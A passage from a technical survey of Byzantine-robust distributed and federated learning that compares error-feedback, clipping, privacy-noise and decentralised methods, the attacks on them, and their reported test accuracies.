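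The experiments used 200 workers, and most of the attacks were crude. Error feedback sped up convergence in a regression problem where 10 or 20 corrupted workers added random noise to their gradients. A small network trained on MNIST with the same discarding rule, but without error feedback, performed about as well as one trained with an uncompressed trimmed mean. In some tests, training converged with 40% of the workers corrupted, far above the share the proofs cover.

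Compressing messages can make a standard robust rule ineffective. In another regression test, each worker sent 100 of 1,000 entries, and 10% of the workers were corrupted. Discarding messages by length worked better than the trimmed mean, probably because each entry was zero in most messages. If the workers' choices of entries were spread evenly, only about 20 of the 200 messages had a non-zero value for any given entry. A trimmed mean that drops the 20 largest and 20 smallest values would then average little except zeros.

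### A robust rule over the workers' estimates

The newer form of error feedback, EF21, avoids both problems. The server keeps a full estimate v_i of each worker's gradient, and the worker sends only a compressed correction to it. In Byz-EF21, which Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning*, introduced, the server applies a robust rule F to these estimates in place of the average:

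v_i ← v_i + C(∇L_i − v_i), with F(v_1, …, v_n) as the result.

The aggregation rule compares full vectors, which converge as the gradients do. In the (3, 2) example, every honest worker's estimate is exactly (3, 2) after two rounds. Even if the rule gives an estimate little weight in one round, the server still stores the correction.

In the five-worker example, when the server used Clip21 with a plain average, the corrupted worker's estimate climbed to 100 and raised the result to 20.8. Suppose the server takes the median instead. The honest estimates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 from the first round on, so the median is 1.0 whether the corrupted estimate is 1.3 or 100. This holds even if the corrupted worker skips the clipping and jumps to 100 at once.

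The proof requires each worker to compute its gradient on all its data in every round. It also requires an aggregation rule that adapts to the spread of the honest workers' vectors without taking that spread as an input. Centred clipping meets this second requirement with an adaptive radius but not with a fixed one.

The expected squared length of the gradient falls at a rate of 1/T over T rounds, down to a permanent error that depends on how much the honest workers' data differ. If the spread of honest gradients never exceeds ζ², this error is at most (4ν + 2√ν)ζ² for a rule with robustness coefficient ν. If the spread can grow with the gradient, the proof holds only when very few workers are corrupted. For B² = 2, it allows only about 1% of workers to be corrupted, even when the constant c in the first definition of robustness is 1, while no method can tolerate more than 25%.

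The bound on the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/q, so sending a tenth of the entries can take ten times as many rounds. The theory therefore does not guarantee that compression reduces the total data sent, and any saving depends on real problems being easier than the worst case. The paper's main experiments test two related methods that compress at random and do not use this form of error feedback, so the results are not evidence for Byz-EF21.

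Rammal and colleagues also describe a version that compresses messages in both directions. The server sends the workers a compressed correction to their copy of the model, and they compute their gradients on that copy.

### Momentum removes the need for full gradients

Computing a gradient over all of a worker's data is too slow for large datasets. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering*, adapted the repair that Fatkhullin and colleagues had found for EF21 with honest workers. Each worker compresses the gap between its momentum m_i and its estimate, and the server again applies a robust rule to the estimates:

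v_i ← v_i + C(m_i − v_i).

This method, Byz-EF21-SGDM, works with batches of any size, even a single example. With noisy gradients, the squared gradient length falls like 1/√T over T rounds. Compression affects only terms that shrink faster, so it hardly changes the number of rounds needed in a long enough run. Sending a tenth of the entries then cuts total communication to about a tenth, not counting the data needed to identify those entries.

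Byz-DM21, by Li and colleagues, averages the momentum a second time before compressing it:

1. m_i ← βm_i + (1 − β)g_i
2. u_i ← βu_i + (1 − β)m_i
3. v_i ← v_i + C(u_i − v_i)

Averaging twice leaves much less fresh noise in the gap that each worker has to compress than a single, slower average would. With β = 0.9, a new batch gradient enters m_i with a weight of 0.1 but enters u_i with a weight of only 0.01. A single average with β = 0.95, in which the gradients have about the same average age, would give it a weight of 0.05.

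The variance-reduced form, Byz-VR-DM21, replaces the first average with the variance-reduced momentum described earlier, which requires two gradients per round. The proof also assumes that the loss on every example is smooth, not just the average loss. In return, the squared gradient length falls faster.

The next table compares the guarantees. The last three columns give the bound on the permanent error as a multiple of ζ²:

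| Method | Decrease over T rounds | Permanent error | ν = 0.1 | ν = 0.01 | ν = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byz-EF21 (full gradients) | 1/T | (4ν + 2√ν)ζ² | 1.03 | 0.24 | 0.067 |
| Byz-EF21-SGDM | 1/√T | 18νζ² | 1.80 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| Byz-DM21 | 1/√T | 32νζ² | 3.20 | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | 1/T^(2/3) | 32νζ² | 3.20 | 0.32 | 0.032 |

Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both present their permanent error as smaller than Byz-EF21's. Their error is of order νζ², which is smaller than Byz-EF21's order of √ν ζ² when few workers are corrupted, and matches the known limit when the aggregation rule is good enough. With constants included, however, the single-momentum bound is lower than Byz-EF21's only when ν is below about 0.02, which requires less than 2% of workers to be corrupted. The double-momentum bounds are lower only when ν is below about 0.005.

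The square root came from the proof, not the method. With full gradients and no momentum, Byz-EF21-SGDM is the same algorithm as Byz-EF21, and the newer proof gives it an error of 18νζ².

The theoretical case for double momentum is also mixed. Double momentum removes one of the slower-shrinking compression terms from the bound, which helps at moderate accuracy, but the largest noise term contains ν + 1 where the single-momentum bound has ν. When no worker is corrupted and ν is zero, the single-momentum bound improves as the number of workers grows, but the printed theorem for Byz-DM21 gives no such speedup. A remark after the theorem claims the speedup but omits the 1 from ν + 1.

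### Tests of the compressed methods

Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier on a 5% sample of FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in 62 classes. They divided the data equally among 20 workers, nine of them corrupted, and each message contained a tenth of the entries. The server applied nearest-neighbour mixing before each robust rule. Byz-EF21-SGDM reached these test accuracies:

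| Rule after mixing | No attack | Sign-flipping | Inner-product manipulation | Label-flipping | A little is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 80.4% | 77.5% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 70.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.1% | 76.1% | 74.9% | 75.6% | 70.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.3% | 75.8% | 74.7% | 75.5% | 70.3% |

These results are good for a corrupted share of 45%, where the theoretical guarantee is very weak. With nine of 20 workers corrupted, every rule has a ν of at least 4.5, so the permanent error in the bound is at least 81ζ².

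Li and colleagues tested their two double-momentum methods by training a logistic regression model on a9a, a standard dataset for two-class classification. Eight of the 20 workers were corrupted, and the data differed between workers. Under the same four attacks, both methods reduced the training loss faster than Byz-EF21-SGDM and two methods without this kind of error feedback. The variance-reduced double-momentum method was faster than the other and kept the variance of the honest workers' messages low throughout.

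The comparisons with methods outside the EF21 family do not isolate the effect of error feedback, because the compressors also differed. The EF21 methods kept the largest entries of each correction, while the other methods kept random entries because their theory requires an unbiased compressor, one whose output equals its input on average. Some of the EF21 methods' advantage may therefore come from keeping the largest entries.

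The attacks may also have been weaker than they could have been. "A little is enough" hides a hostile vector within the spread of the vectors that the rule compares. Here the rule compares the accumulated estimates, but Liu and colleagues had the attackers hide within the spread of the corrections. Small corrections that always point the same way can add up to an estimate far from the honest ones, and a robust rule can limit the influence of such an estimate. A better attacker would choose corrections that kept its estimate just inside the honest spread. Even as tested, "A little is enough" was the most damaging of the four attacks.

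### Adding privacy noise

Byz-Clip21-SGD2M (Islamov et al., 2026) replaces compression with clipping and adds noise for privacy. It uses local differential privacy, in which each worker adds the noise before sending its message, which limits what even the server can learn about any one example. With a privacy budget of ε, changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small failure probability, so a smaller budget gives stronger privacy.

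Each worker keeps a momentum m_i and an estimate v_i, and the server keeps its own copy w_i of each estimate. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far each correction moves the estimates. One round works as follows:

1. The server updates the model with the last aggregate and sends it to the workers.
2. Each honest worker computes a batch gradient and updates its momentum m_i.
3. It clips the gap between the momentum and its estimate: c_i = clip_τ(m_i − v_i).
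4. It draws a random vector ω_i from a normal distribution and sends c_i + ω_i. A corrupted worker sends any vector it likes.
5. The honest worker updates its own estimate without the noise: v_i ← v_i + λc_i.
6. The server adds λ times each received message to its copy w_i.
7. The server computes the next aggregate, F(w_1, …, w_n), with a robust rule F.

Only the robust aggregation rule protects against corrupted workers. Clipping does not limit what they send, because the server never checks that a message is short enough, and the proof allows corrupted workers to send vectors of any length.

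Clipping and noise protect privacy. As in Clip21 with momentum, the estimate v_i prevents clipping from stalling training, and worker momentum reduces the bias that clipping causes.

The factor λ is the second momentum in Clip21-SGD2M, and it stops privacy noise from building up in the server's copies. The proof uses a λ of order 1/T, which keeps the total noise from growing with the length of the run. But this also limits how far honest workers' estimates can move, to a total of only about τ over the run.

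### Why privacy and robustness conflict

Privacy noise spreads out the honest messages and gives corrupted workers more room to hide. The guarantee reflects this. It bounds the average squared gradient length over the run by an expression that grows with

R = √d/(ε√(n − f)) + √ν·√d/ε + √ν,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of privacy alone and the last is the cost of corruption alone. In the middle term the two multiply.

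A rough calculation explains the terms that involve privacy. A budget of ε over T rounds requires noise with a standard deviation of about τ√T/ε in each entry. Over T rounds, independent noise in d entries adds up to a vector of length about λ · √T · √d · τ√T/ε, or λTτ√d/ε. Clipping limits the honest signal in the same copy to a length of λTτ, so the noise can be √d/ε times as long as the signal. Averaging n − f honest copies divides the noise by √(n − f), which gives the privacy term. The middle term arises because a robust rule can miss the honest average by √ν times the spread of the individual copies, and averaging does not reduce that spread.

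For a small model with 10,000 parameters, a budget of 10 and the best possible ν, the terms are:

| Term | 25 workers, 2 corrupted | 2,500 workers, 200 corrupted | 2,500 workers, none corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 2.1 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Privacy times corruption | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Corruption | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |

Adding honest workers nearly solves the privacy problem when no workers are corrupted, but if 8% are corrupted, adding more workers does not change the middle term.

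The theorem guarantees little for networks of realistic size. The full bound is of order Δ_0(R + R^(2/3)), where Δ_0 is at least the initial excess loss times the smoothness constant L. For a smooth loss, the squared gradient norm at the starting point is at most twice that product, so the bound guarantees no progress once R exceeds about 1. With a budget of 10 and 8% of workers corrupted, the middle term of R alone exceeds 1 when the model has more than about 1,050 parameters.

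The theorem does rely on weaker assumptions. It requires smooth losses and batch noise with few extreme values, but it doesn't limit the length of the gradients, as earlier proofs often did. It assumes a limit on the differences between the workers' gradients only at the starting point, where some finite limit always exists. It also holds with high probability for a single run, instead of only on average over many runs. Islamov and colleagues point out that the bound for DP-BREM, an earlier method that combines clipping with privacy, is better than the known limit allows because its proof unrealistically assumes that the honest workers' momenta are independent draws from one distribution.

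They call their analysis "essentially tight" because the bound has a similar form to a known lower bound for strongly convex losses. The bound is not tight for corruption alone, because its last term, √ν, does not vanish when all honest workers hold the same data, a case where robust training can avoid a permanent error. They leave matching the separate limits for privacy and corruption to future work.

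### Without the noise, clipping is unnecessary

Islamov and colleagues note that clipping is unnecessary without privacy noise, and they then set τ to infinity and λ to 1. Each correction closes the whole gap between the estimate v_i and the momentum m_i, so the two are always equal and the server no longer has to store any estimates. The method reduces to worker momentum with a robust aggregation rule, which Karimireddy and colleagues had already analysed for workers with different data.

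The simpler method also has the better guarantee. A separate theorem bounds its permanent error at order νζ², which matches the known limit and disappears when the honest workers' data are identical. This is the clearest evidence that the method's robustness does not come from error feedback and clipping.

When only some of the workers take part in each round, corrupted workers may happen to form a majority of the participants, which makes a robust aggregation rule fail. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, proves that clipping gradient differences can itself make training robust to such rounds.

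Keeping an estimate for each worker also takes more memory, because the server has to store n vectors the size of the model, whereas centred clipping stores one. The server also cannot use secure aggregation with a median or trimmed mean as simply as it can with centred clipping at a fixed radius. In Byz-Clip21-SGD2M, the server can read every message, and only the added noise protects the data.

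### The MNIST tests

Islamov and colleagues trained two small networks on MNIST, dividing the data equally among 20 honest clients and adding varying numbers of corrupted ones. They used privacy budgets of 3, 8, 13, 18 and 23 and ran each setting with three random seeds. Depending on the attack, the corrupted clients either sent the average honest message multiplied by −10 or trained on flipped labels.

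They compared Byz-Clip21-SGD2M with Byz-Clip-SGD, a simpler clipping method, and Safe-DSHB, an earlier private and robust method with momentum. They report that it matched or exceeded the accuracy of both in all configurations. Since it sometimes only matched them, error feedback is not always worth its extra memory. The earlier tests of Clip21 with privacy noise and no corrupted workers support the same conclusion.

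Most of these budgets give weak formal privacy. A budget of 3 allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 20, a budget of 8 by about 3,000, and a budget of 23 by almost ten billion. The budgets also cover only one training run. For each method, the researchers tried five learning rates and six clipping radii, and choosing the best combination reveals more about the data. The comparison is still fair because this applies equally to all three methods, but a real deployment would have to count the privacy lost in tuning.

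The attack that multiplied the average honest message by −10 was not well hidden. Averaging 20 honest messages divides the privacy noise by about 4.5, so the attack vector had about 2.2 times as much noise as an honest message. An attacker who kept its accumulated copy within the honest spread would test the middle term of the bound more directly, because that term measures how much harm a corrupted worker can do while hidden in the privacy noise.

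## Which attacks weaken centred clipping?

In 2022, Özfatura and colleagues designed the most damaging known attack on centred clipping. It aims at the clipping centre instead of the honest mean. With five of 25 workers corrupted and a clipping radius of τ = 1, it cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 48.9% at β = 0.99, the momentum setting that Karimireddy and colleagues recommend. A badly chosen radius can also make training fail without an attacker.

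### A centre that every worker knows

The centre is the previous round's aggregate, which the server uses to update the model it sends to every worker. A worker that knows the learning rate can therefore calculate the centre from two successive models.

Earlier attacks did not use this. "A little is enough" and inner-product manipulation both build their vectors around the current honest mean, which usually lies some way from the centre. Suppose that distance is 3, the attackers add a push of length 1 at right angles to it, and τ is 1. Their message is √10 (about 3.16) from the centre, and clipping shortens the whole deviation to 1. The clipped message has a pull of 0.95 towards the honest mean and a push of only 0.32 sideways, so it does more good than harm.

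If the attackers build the same push around the centre, their deviation has length 1 and the server does not clip it. The sideways push is then about three times as strong, and the helpful pull is gone. Özfatura and colleagues argue that centred clipping owed much of its earlier success to attackers aiming at the wrong point, and that this gave "a false sense of security".

### Why the push goes sideways

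Clipping limits the length of a deviation but not its direction, so an attacker can choose the most harmful direction. Pushing directly against the honest mean is a poor choice for a small minority of corrupted workers, because it mostly shortens the average without reversing it.

The relocated orthogonal perturbation attack (ROP) pushes the aggregate roughly at right angles to the centre. Worker momentum protects against other attacks but helps this one, because it makes the aggregate change slowly. The perpendicular direction is therefore nearly the same in successive rounds, and the pushes add up. Each poisoned aggregate also becomes the centre for the next round of clipping.

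At τ = 1 and β = 0.9, the hostile messages had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 with the centre, compared with 0.07 for the honest ones. A filter that rejected messages pointing away from the centre would therefore reject honest workers before attackers.

In the earlier five-worker example, one worker's steady push moved the result τ/4 from the honest mean. Five of 25 workers pushing sideways by τ can move it just as far if the honest messages stay fixed and unclipped. Momentum reduces the spread of the honest messages but does not change this distance, because τ is fixed.

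### What the attack cost in accuracy

Özfatura and colleagues trained small image classifiers with 25 workers, five of them corrupted, and averaged five runs. They tested both identical data and moderately different data, where each worker had its own mix of classes. The table shows centred clipping at τ = 1. FMNIST is a collection of small clothing images, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last column gives the range across the other four attacks:

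| Data | ROP, β = 0 | ROP, β = 0.9 | ROP, β = 0.99 | Other attacks, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST, identical | 70.6% | 79.3% | 83.8% | 88.5–90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, identical | 22.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 81.9–85.8% |
| CIFAR-100, identical | 6.4% | 10.7% | 19.2% | 53.4–61.1% |
| MNIST, different | 78.8% | 95.4% | 97.7% | 97.8–99.0% |
| FMNIST, different | 68.0% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 87.3–90.1% |
| CIFAR-10, different | 19.6% | 23.6% | 26.4% | 60.8–83.8% |

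They published attack-free accuracy only as curves, but they reported that at β = 0.99 the attack lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points on FMNIST with identical data, nearly 35 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on CIFAR-100. The attack barely reduced accuracy on MNIST with high momentum, so easy datasets are a poor test of a defence.

The attack also works against rules that have no centre. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with identical data and β = 0.99 as the number of corrupted workers rises:

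| Corrupted, out of 25 | Centred clipping, τ = 1 | Geometric median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1% | 85.7% | 85.9% |
| 2 | 79.6% | 81.9% | 82.4% |
| 3 | 65.9% | 70.9% | 76.1% |
| 5 | 48.9% | 52.6% | 65.9% |
| 7 | 45.8% | 46.6% | 49.2% |
| 10 | 32.1% | 40.0% | 40.8% |
| 12 | 25.0% | 33.8% | 34.3% |

Centred clipping comes last in every row, although it was the best of the three against "a little is enough" with five corrupted workers. Without momentum, one corrupted worker cut its accuracy to 60.4%, while its accuracy stayed at 85% or more under the other attacks.

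Reducing the radius to 0.1 does not reliably help. With five corrupted workers, it raised accuracy from 48.9% to 64.8% at β = 0.99 but lowered it from 46.2% to 39.8% at β = 0.9.

The attackers in the main tests could see the honest messages, but they hardly needed to. A version of the attack that used only the broadcast centre cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 40.1% at β = 0.9 and 57.0% at β = 0.99. Hiding the centre would only partly prevent the damage, because a version that ignored it and used only the honest mean still cut accuracy to 69.4% at β = 0.9 and 71.3% at β = 0.99.

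### A repair that moves the centre

Özfatura and colleagues propose sequential centred clipping, which changes the centre several times within each round:

1. The server sorts the workers by how closely their messages point in the centre's direction, and divides the sorted list into clusters.
2. It forms small buckets by drawing one worker at random from each cluster. Corrupted workers that send similar messages should fall into the same cluster and so end up in different buckets.
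3. It averages the first bucket and clips that average around the previous aggregate.
4. The result becomes the centre for the second bucket, and so on through all the buckets.

An attacker cannot predict the later centres because they depend on the random draw. In tests on CIFAR-10 with buckets of three, the repair raised accuracy under every attack, whether workers held identical or different data. Özfatura and colleagues recommend using it with β = 0.9, and report that accuracy at this setting is close to that of attack-free training. A variant that clips twice fully restored accuracy under ROP but did no better than ordinary centred clipping against the other attacks.

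These tests do not show how well the repair would work against an attacker who expected it. The ROP attack used in the tests aims at the previous aggregate, which is now the centre for the first bucket only. The version that aims at the honest mean needs no centre and would have been a harder test. Özfatura and colleagues also acknowledge that the repair is weak against the "a little is enough" attack. When honest messages vary a lot, the attack's vectors can be spread over several clusters, so that some buckets contain more than one corrupted worker.

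The sequential algorithm as printed can also give a corrupted worker more influence than an ordinary clipping step does. An ordinary step lets one worker move the result by at most τ/n. In the sequential version, each bucket can move it by up to τ, and one corrupted worker with a long enough vector can dominate its bucket's average. A corrupted worker in the last bucket could then move the final result up to 25 times as far as in an ordinary step with 25 workers. If the radius τ is too large to clip anything, the result is the average of the last three messages.

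Sorting the workers also requires reading their individual messages, so the repair does not work with simple secure aggregation. In the secure version of centred clipping described earlier, the server cannot hide the centre because workers need it to clip their own messages.

The later paper *FedSECA* agrees that a known reference point makes centred clipping vulnerable, and it compares its method with several rules, including a sequential version of centred clipping with buckets of two. *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) increased the size of the shift in the "a little is enough" attack. Centred clipping with τ = 1 began to shorten the larger shifts, but they stayed at right angles to the centre. The paper's own attack concentrates a large perturbation on a small subset of the model's parameters, which makes it stronger but somewhat easier to detect.

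### When most messages agree exactly

With a fixed radius, a corrupted worker can move the result even when all the honest workers agree, as in the five-worker example. Peng and colleagues call a rule majority-dominant if it returns a vector z whenever the honest messages all equal z and make up more than half of all messages. In January 2026, they proved that one-step centred clipping with practical settings lacks this property.

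In the proof, the rule is centred at z, the best possible centre, and every corrupted worker sends the same vector, which differs from z. The result then moves away from z unless τ is zero, in which case new messages would have no effect.

The trimmed mean passes this test if it drops enough values. So does FABA, a rule that repeatedly discards the message furthest from the average.

This result seems to conflict with a theorem in an earlier paper by the same group, *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024). Under that theorem, for any corrupted share δ below one half, one step of centred clipping has an error of at most √(24δ) times the distance from the honest mean to the furthest honest message. When all honest messages agree, that distance is zero, so the error must be zero too.

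The two results use different radii. The 2024 theorem sets τ to 2√((1 − δ)/δ) times the largest honest distance, which is six times that distance for δ = 0.1. This radius shrinks to zero when the honest workers agree. A server cannot compute it without knowing which workers are honest, but it can use the adaptive radius of Gaucher and colleagues, which also shrinks to zero when the honest workers agree.

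### Mislabelled data

Majority dominance sounds like an obvious virtue, but it can be a handicap when workers hold different data. Suppose nine of ten workers send 0 and the tenth sends 1. If the tenth has wrong labels, the honest mean is 0. If the tenth is an honest worker with unusual data and one of the others has wrong labels, the honest mean is 1/9, or about 0.111. The server cannot tell which is true:

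| Rule | Result | Error if the tenth is mislabelled | Error if the tenth is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any majority-dominant rule | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Centred clipping, centre 0, τ = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.061 |
| Plain average | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.011 |

Here, centred clipping has the smallest worst-case error of the three because it neither ignores the unusual message nor accepts it in full.

The plain average is a serious option only because a poisoned worker still computes a real gradient, but with wrong labels. If that gradient lies within a distance A of the honest mean, the average of all the messages differs from the honest mean by at most δA. Peng and colleagues show that when workers' data differ greatly, A is of the same order as ξ, the largest distance between an honest gradient and the honest mean. The squared error of the average is then of order δ²ξ², whereas the 2024 theorem guarantees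 only 24δξ² for centred clipping. At δ = 0.1, the factors multiplying ξ² are 0.01 and 2.4. The bound for centred clipping is loose, so the true gap may be much smaller.

Peng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error of robust rules under label poisoning, and use it to show when a weighted mean does better. The bound covers only majority-dominant rules, so it does not show that a weighted mean beats centred clipping.

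Peng and colleagues ran their experiments on networks of machines without a server. On CIFAR-100, with ten machines that each held ten of the 100 classes and one that flipped its labels, the weighted mean did best on a layout where the poisoned machine cut the honest ones off from each other. They report severe losses there for the trimmed mean, FABA, the geometric median and two other rules, but do not list centred clipping among them. The weighted mean lost its advantage when the machines had similar data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, it did worse than the robust rules when the machines had identical or mildly different data, and came second to the geometric median when each machine held different classes.

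Centred clipping stayed accurate despite wrong labels in Özfatura and colleagues' tests with a server. On CIFAR-10, with moderately different data across workers, five of 25 workers mislabelling and β = 0.9, it reached 85.0% accuracy at τ = 1, compared with 84.6% for the geometric median and 74.3% for the trimmed mean. They did not test a plain average, which an operator could reasonably choose if wrong labels were the only threat, for instance because verified software computes every gradient. However, a single worker that can send arbitrary vectors would ruin a plain average.

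### Three kinds of failure

An attack can do real harm while staying within the proved bound. The threat model lets corrupted workers see everything, so ROP may use the centre. Its success does not contradict the theorems, because they limit the error in each round but do not make it zero. For example, with the adaptive radius and five corrupted workers out of 25, the guarantee allows the result to lie one standard deviation of the honest messages from their mean, in the same direction every round.

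Apart from any attack, a wrong radius or centre can weaken centred clipping because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, its guarantee depends on both. In Özfatura and colleagues' tests where workers held different data, a radius of τ = 0.1 with momentum β = 0.99 stopped training from converging properly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 even when every worker was honest. With one mislabelling worker on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 48.9% at τ = 0.1 and 84.8% at τ = 1. They suggest that the server learns too slowly because the radius is small and high momentum gives each new gradient little weight. An operator can detect this fault by training with trusted workers only.

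Both problems probably contribute to the losses from ROP at τ = 1, since a fixed radius does not tighten the limit on attackers when the honest workers agree more closely. Özfatura and colleagues tested only fixed radii, so their results do not show how much an adaptive radius would help.

The third kind of failure occurs when an assumption behind the guarantee is false. The 2021 theorem for centred clipping assumes that honest workers draw on the same data, and ROP did far more damage on CIFAR-10 when their data differed. All the guarantees also assume an honest majority, but honest workers may not be the majority in every round if only some workers take part. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) describes an attack in which corrupted workers wait for such rounds and then push the model back towards its starting point.

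## Does centred clipping work without a server, with changing workers, or at scale?

Variants of centred clipping have worked in small experiments without a server, with only some workers taking part in each round, or with workers reporting at different times. Each variant needs an extra safeguard, and some attacks still succeed. Nobody appears to have reported using centred clipping to train a language model in a real decentralised run.

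### Clipping around each worker's own model

Without a server, each worker keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges it with the few workers it has a link to. In the standard method, called gossip, each worker then replaces its model with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' models. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, He, Karimireddy and Jaggi add centred clipping to this average. Worker i uses its own model θ_i as the centre:

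θ_i ← θ_i + Σ_j w_ij · clip_τ(θ_j − θ_i)

Here w_ij is the weight that worker i gives to neighbour j. Before each exchange, the worker takes a training step using its own momentum.

Suppose a worker's own value is 1.0, its neighbours send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, and all five values have a weight of 0.2. Plain gossip would move the worker's value to 20.8. With τ = 0.5, the clipped deviations are −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.5, so the value moves only to 1.1.

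Without a server, a corrupted worker has more freedom because it can send a different model to each neighbour. The share of corrupted workers in the whole network therefore matters less than δ_max, the largest total weight that any honest worker gives to corrupted neighbours.

### Why sparse networks tolerate less corruption

The spectral gap γ, which measures how well the honest workers are connected, also matters. If they averaged only among themselves, each round would multiply their distance from agreement by at most 1 − γ. The gap is 1 when every honest worker is linked to every other, and 0 when the honest network is split into separate parts.

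He and colleagues prove that with a suitable radius, one round of ClippedGossip multiplies the distance from agreement by at most

1 − γ + c√δ_max

for a constant c. Gossip brings the workers together and the attackers push them apart, so the bound guarantees progress only if δ_max is below γ²/c². When the workers' data differ, the permanent error is of order δ_max·ζ²/γ², compared with δζ² when there is a server. Halving the spectral gap makes this error four times as large.

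Part of this penalty is unavoidable. Imagine two groups of 100 honest workers, A and B. Within each group everyone has a link to everyone else, but only one link joins the groups. One corrupted worker has a link to each group. The workers want to agree on the average of their values, and everyone in A holds 0. There are two possible cases:

- **Group B also holds 0.** The corrupted worker pretends to lead to a third group, which holds 1. The true average is 0.
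- **Group B holds 1.** The corrupted worker pretends to lead to a third group, which holds 0. The true average is 0.5.

In both cases, A sees one link to a group of zeros and one to a group of ones, and it cannot tell which group is real, so its answer is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the cases. The corrupted worker needs only two of the network's 9,903 links to cause this.

Networks of this shape lower accuracy under some aggregation rules even without an attacker. He et al. gave one group the MNIST digits 0 to 4 and the other the digits 5 to 9. With the geometric median or the trimmed mean, the first group's model reached only 50% accuracy. The worker at the end of the bridge receives many models from its own group and one from the other, and these rules discard the one from the other group. ClippedGossip shortens that model's deviation but keeps its direction, and it did as well as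 plain gossip. Adding one more random link between the groups raised γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286, which in theory lets the network tolerate about 3.4 times as much corrupted weight.

They also tested two better-connected networks, with nine or ten honest workers and two corrupted ones. ClippedGossip did best under every attack, with the geometric median second. These tests probably go beyond the guarantee. With c = 1 and spectral gaps of 0.131 and 0.084, the guarantee covers a corrupted weight of at most 1.7% and 0.7% respectively. A worker that weights itself and four neighbours equally gives a single corrupted neighbour 20% of the weight.

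An attack designed for networks does more damage. If a worker holds 1.0 and three honest neighbours hold 1.1, a corrupted neighbour with the same weight as each of them can cancel their influence by sending 0.7. Clipping with τ = 0.5 leaves this value unchanged because it is only 0.3 from the worker's own. In tests of this "dissensus" attack on the two-group network, accuracy fell sharply as the weight given to corrupted workers rose, and at high weights the two groups had effectively separate models.

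### Peers that check one another

BTARD, the system that Gorbunov and colleagues built, also has no server, but it assumes that every machine can reach every other and has the whole training set. Because the data are public, any machine can recompute another's gradient and catch it cheating. One training step works as follows:

1. A public random seed determines each machine's batch. The machine computes its gradient, cuts it into n slices and publishes a digital fingerprint of each slice.
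2. It sends slice j to machine j, which combines the n slices it receives by centred clipping and returns the result.
3. The machines jointly draw a random direction. Each one publishes a single number per slice, the component of its clipped deviation in that direction.
4. Randomly chosen validators recompute the gradients of randomly chosen machines and compare them with the published fingerprints.

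The third step checks the machines that do the combining. Centred clipping converges to the point where the clipped deviations sum to zero, so the published numbers for each slice must also sum to zero. The machines draw the random direction only after the results are fixed, because a cheating machine that knew it in advance could introduce an error at right angles to it, which the check would miss. The check requires clipping to run until it converges, so a single clipping step is not enough.

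If a validator reports a mismatch, every machine recomputes the disputed gradient, and they ban the accused machine if it cheated or the validator if the accusation was false. A machine can also remove another for breaking the protocol, but only by leaving as well. The honest side therefore loses at most one machine for every corrupted one removed this way. If seven of 16 machines are corrupted, one such removal leaves six corrupted machines out of 14, which is a slightly smaller share.

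Each machine sends and receives about as much gradient data as in ordinary serverless averaging, plus on the order of n² numbers, where n is the number of machines. For 64 machines that is about 4,000 numbers, which is negligible compared with a gradient with millions of entries.

The image test mentioned earlier, with seven corrupted machines out of 16, trained ResNet-18, a classifier with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. The corrupted machines behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step until the others banned them. The attacks included enlarged reversed gradients, "a little is enough", enlarged random vectors, wrong labels, gradients 1,000 steps out of date and inner-product manipulation. With τ = 1 and one validator, training recovered from all of them except "a little is enough", which required two validators (an eighth of the computing power).

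In the same test, centred clipping with a trusted server but no bans failed to protect training against most of the attacks, as did both medians. In BTARD, clipping only has to limit the damage until the corrupted machines are banned. If validators and targets are chosen uniformly and every corrupted machine attacks in every step, catching all seven takes about 37 steps on average.

In the language test, 16 machines trained ALBERT-large, which has about 18 million parameters, on WikiText-103. Seven were again corrupted and began attacking at step 1,000 or 5,000. Some attacks raised the loss considerably, but the model recovered much faster than if training had restarted. Without an attack, BTARD increased the loss by at most 1.3%. Gorbunov and colleagues left out "a little is enough" and inner-product manipulation because attackers would have needed an extra round of communication in every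 step. One of these two attacks was the hardest to stop in the image test.

Banning also improves the bound on training time. Because bans limit how many times each corrupted worker can attack on average, corruption adds a term of order n²δσ²/(mε²) to the number of steps needed to reach a gradient of length ε, where m is the number of validators. Ordinary noise adds a term that grows like 1/ε⁴, so for small enough ε the corruption term becomes minor and adding machines speeds up training again. Without bans, the corruption term also grows like 1/ε⁴.

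BTARD's checks require public data, so they do not suit hospitals or phones with private records. Gorbunov and colleagues propose that newcomers compute correct gradients for many steps before they can influence the model. An attacker with many false identities would then need enough computing power to do this for all of them.

### When only some workers take part

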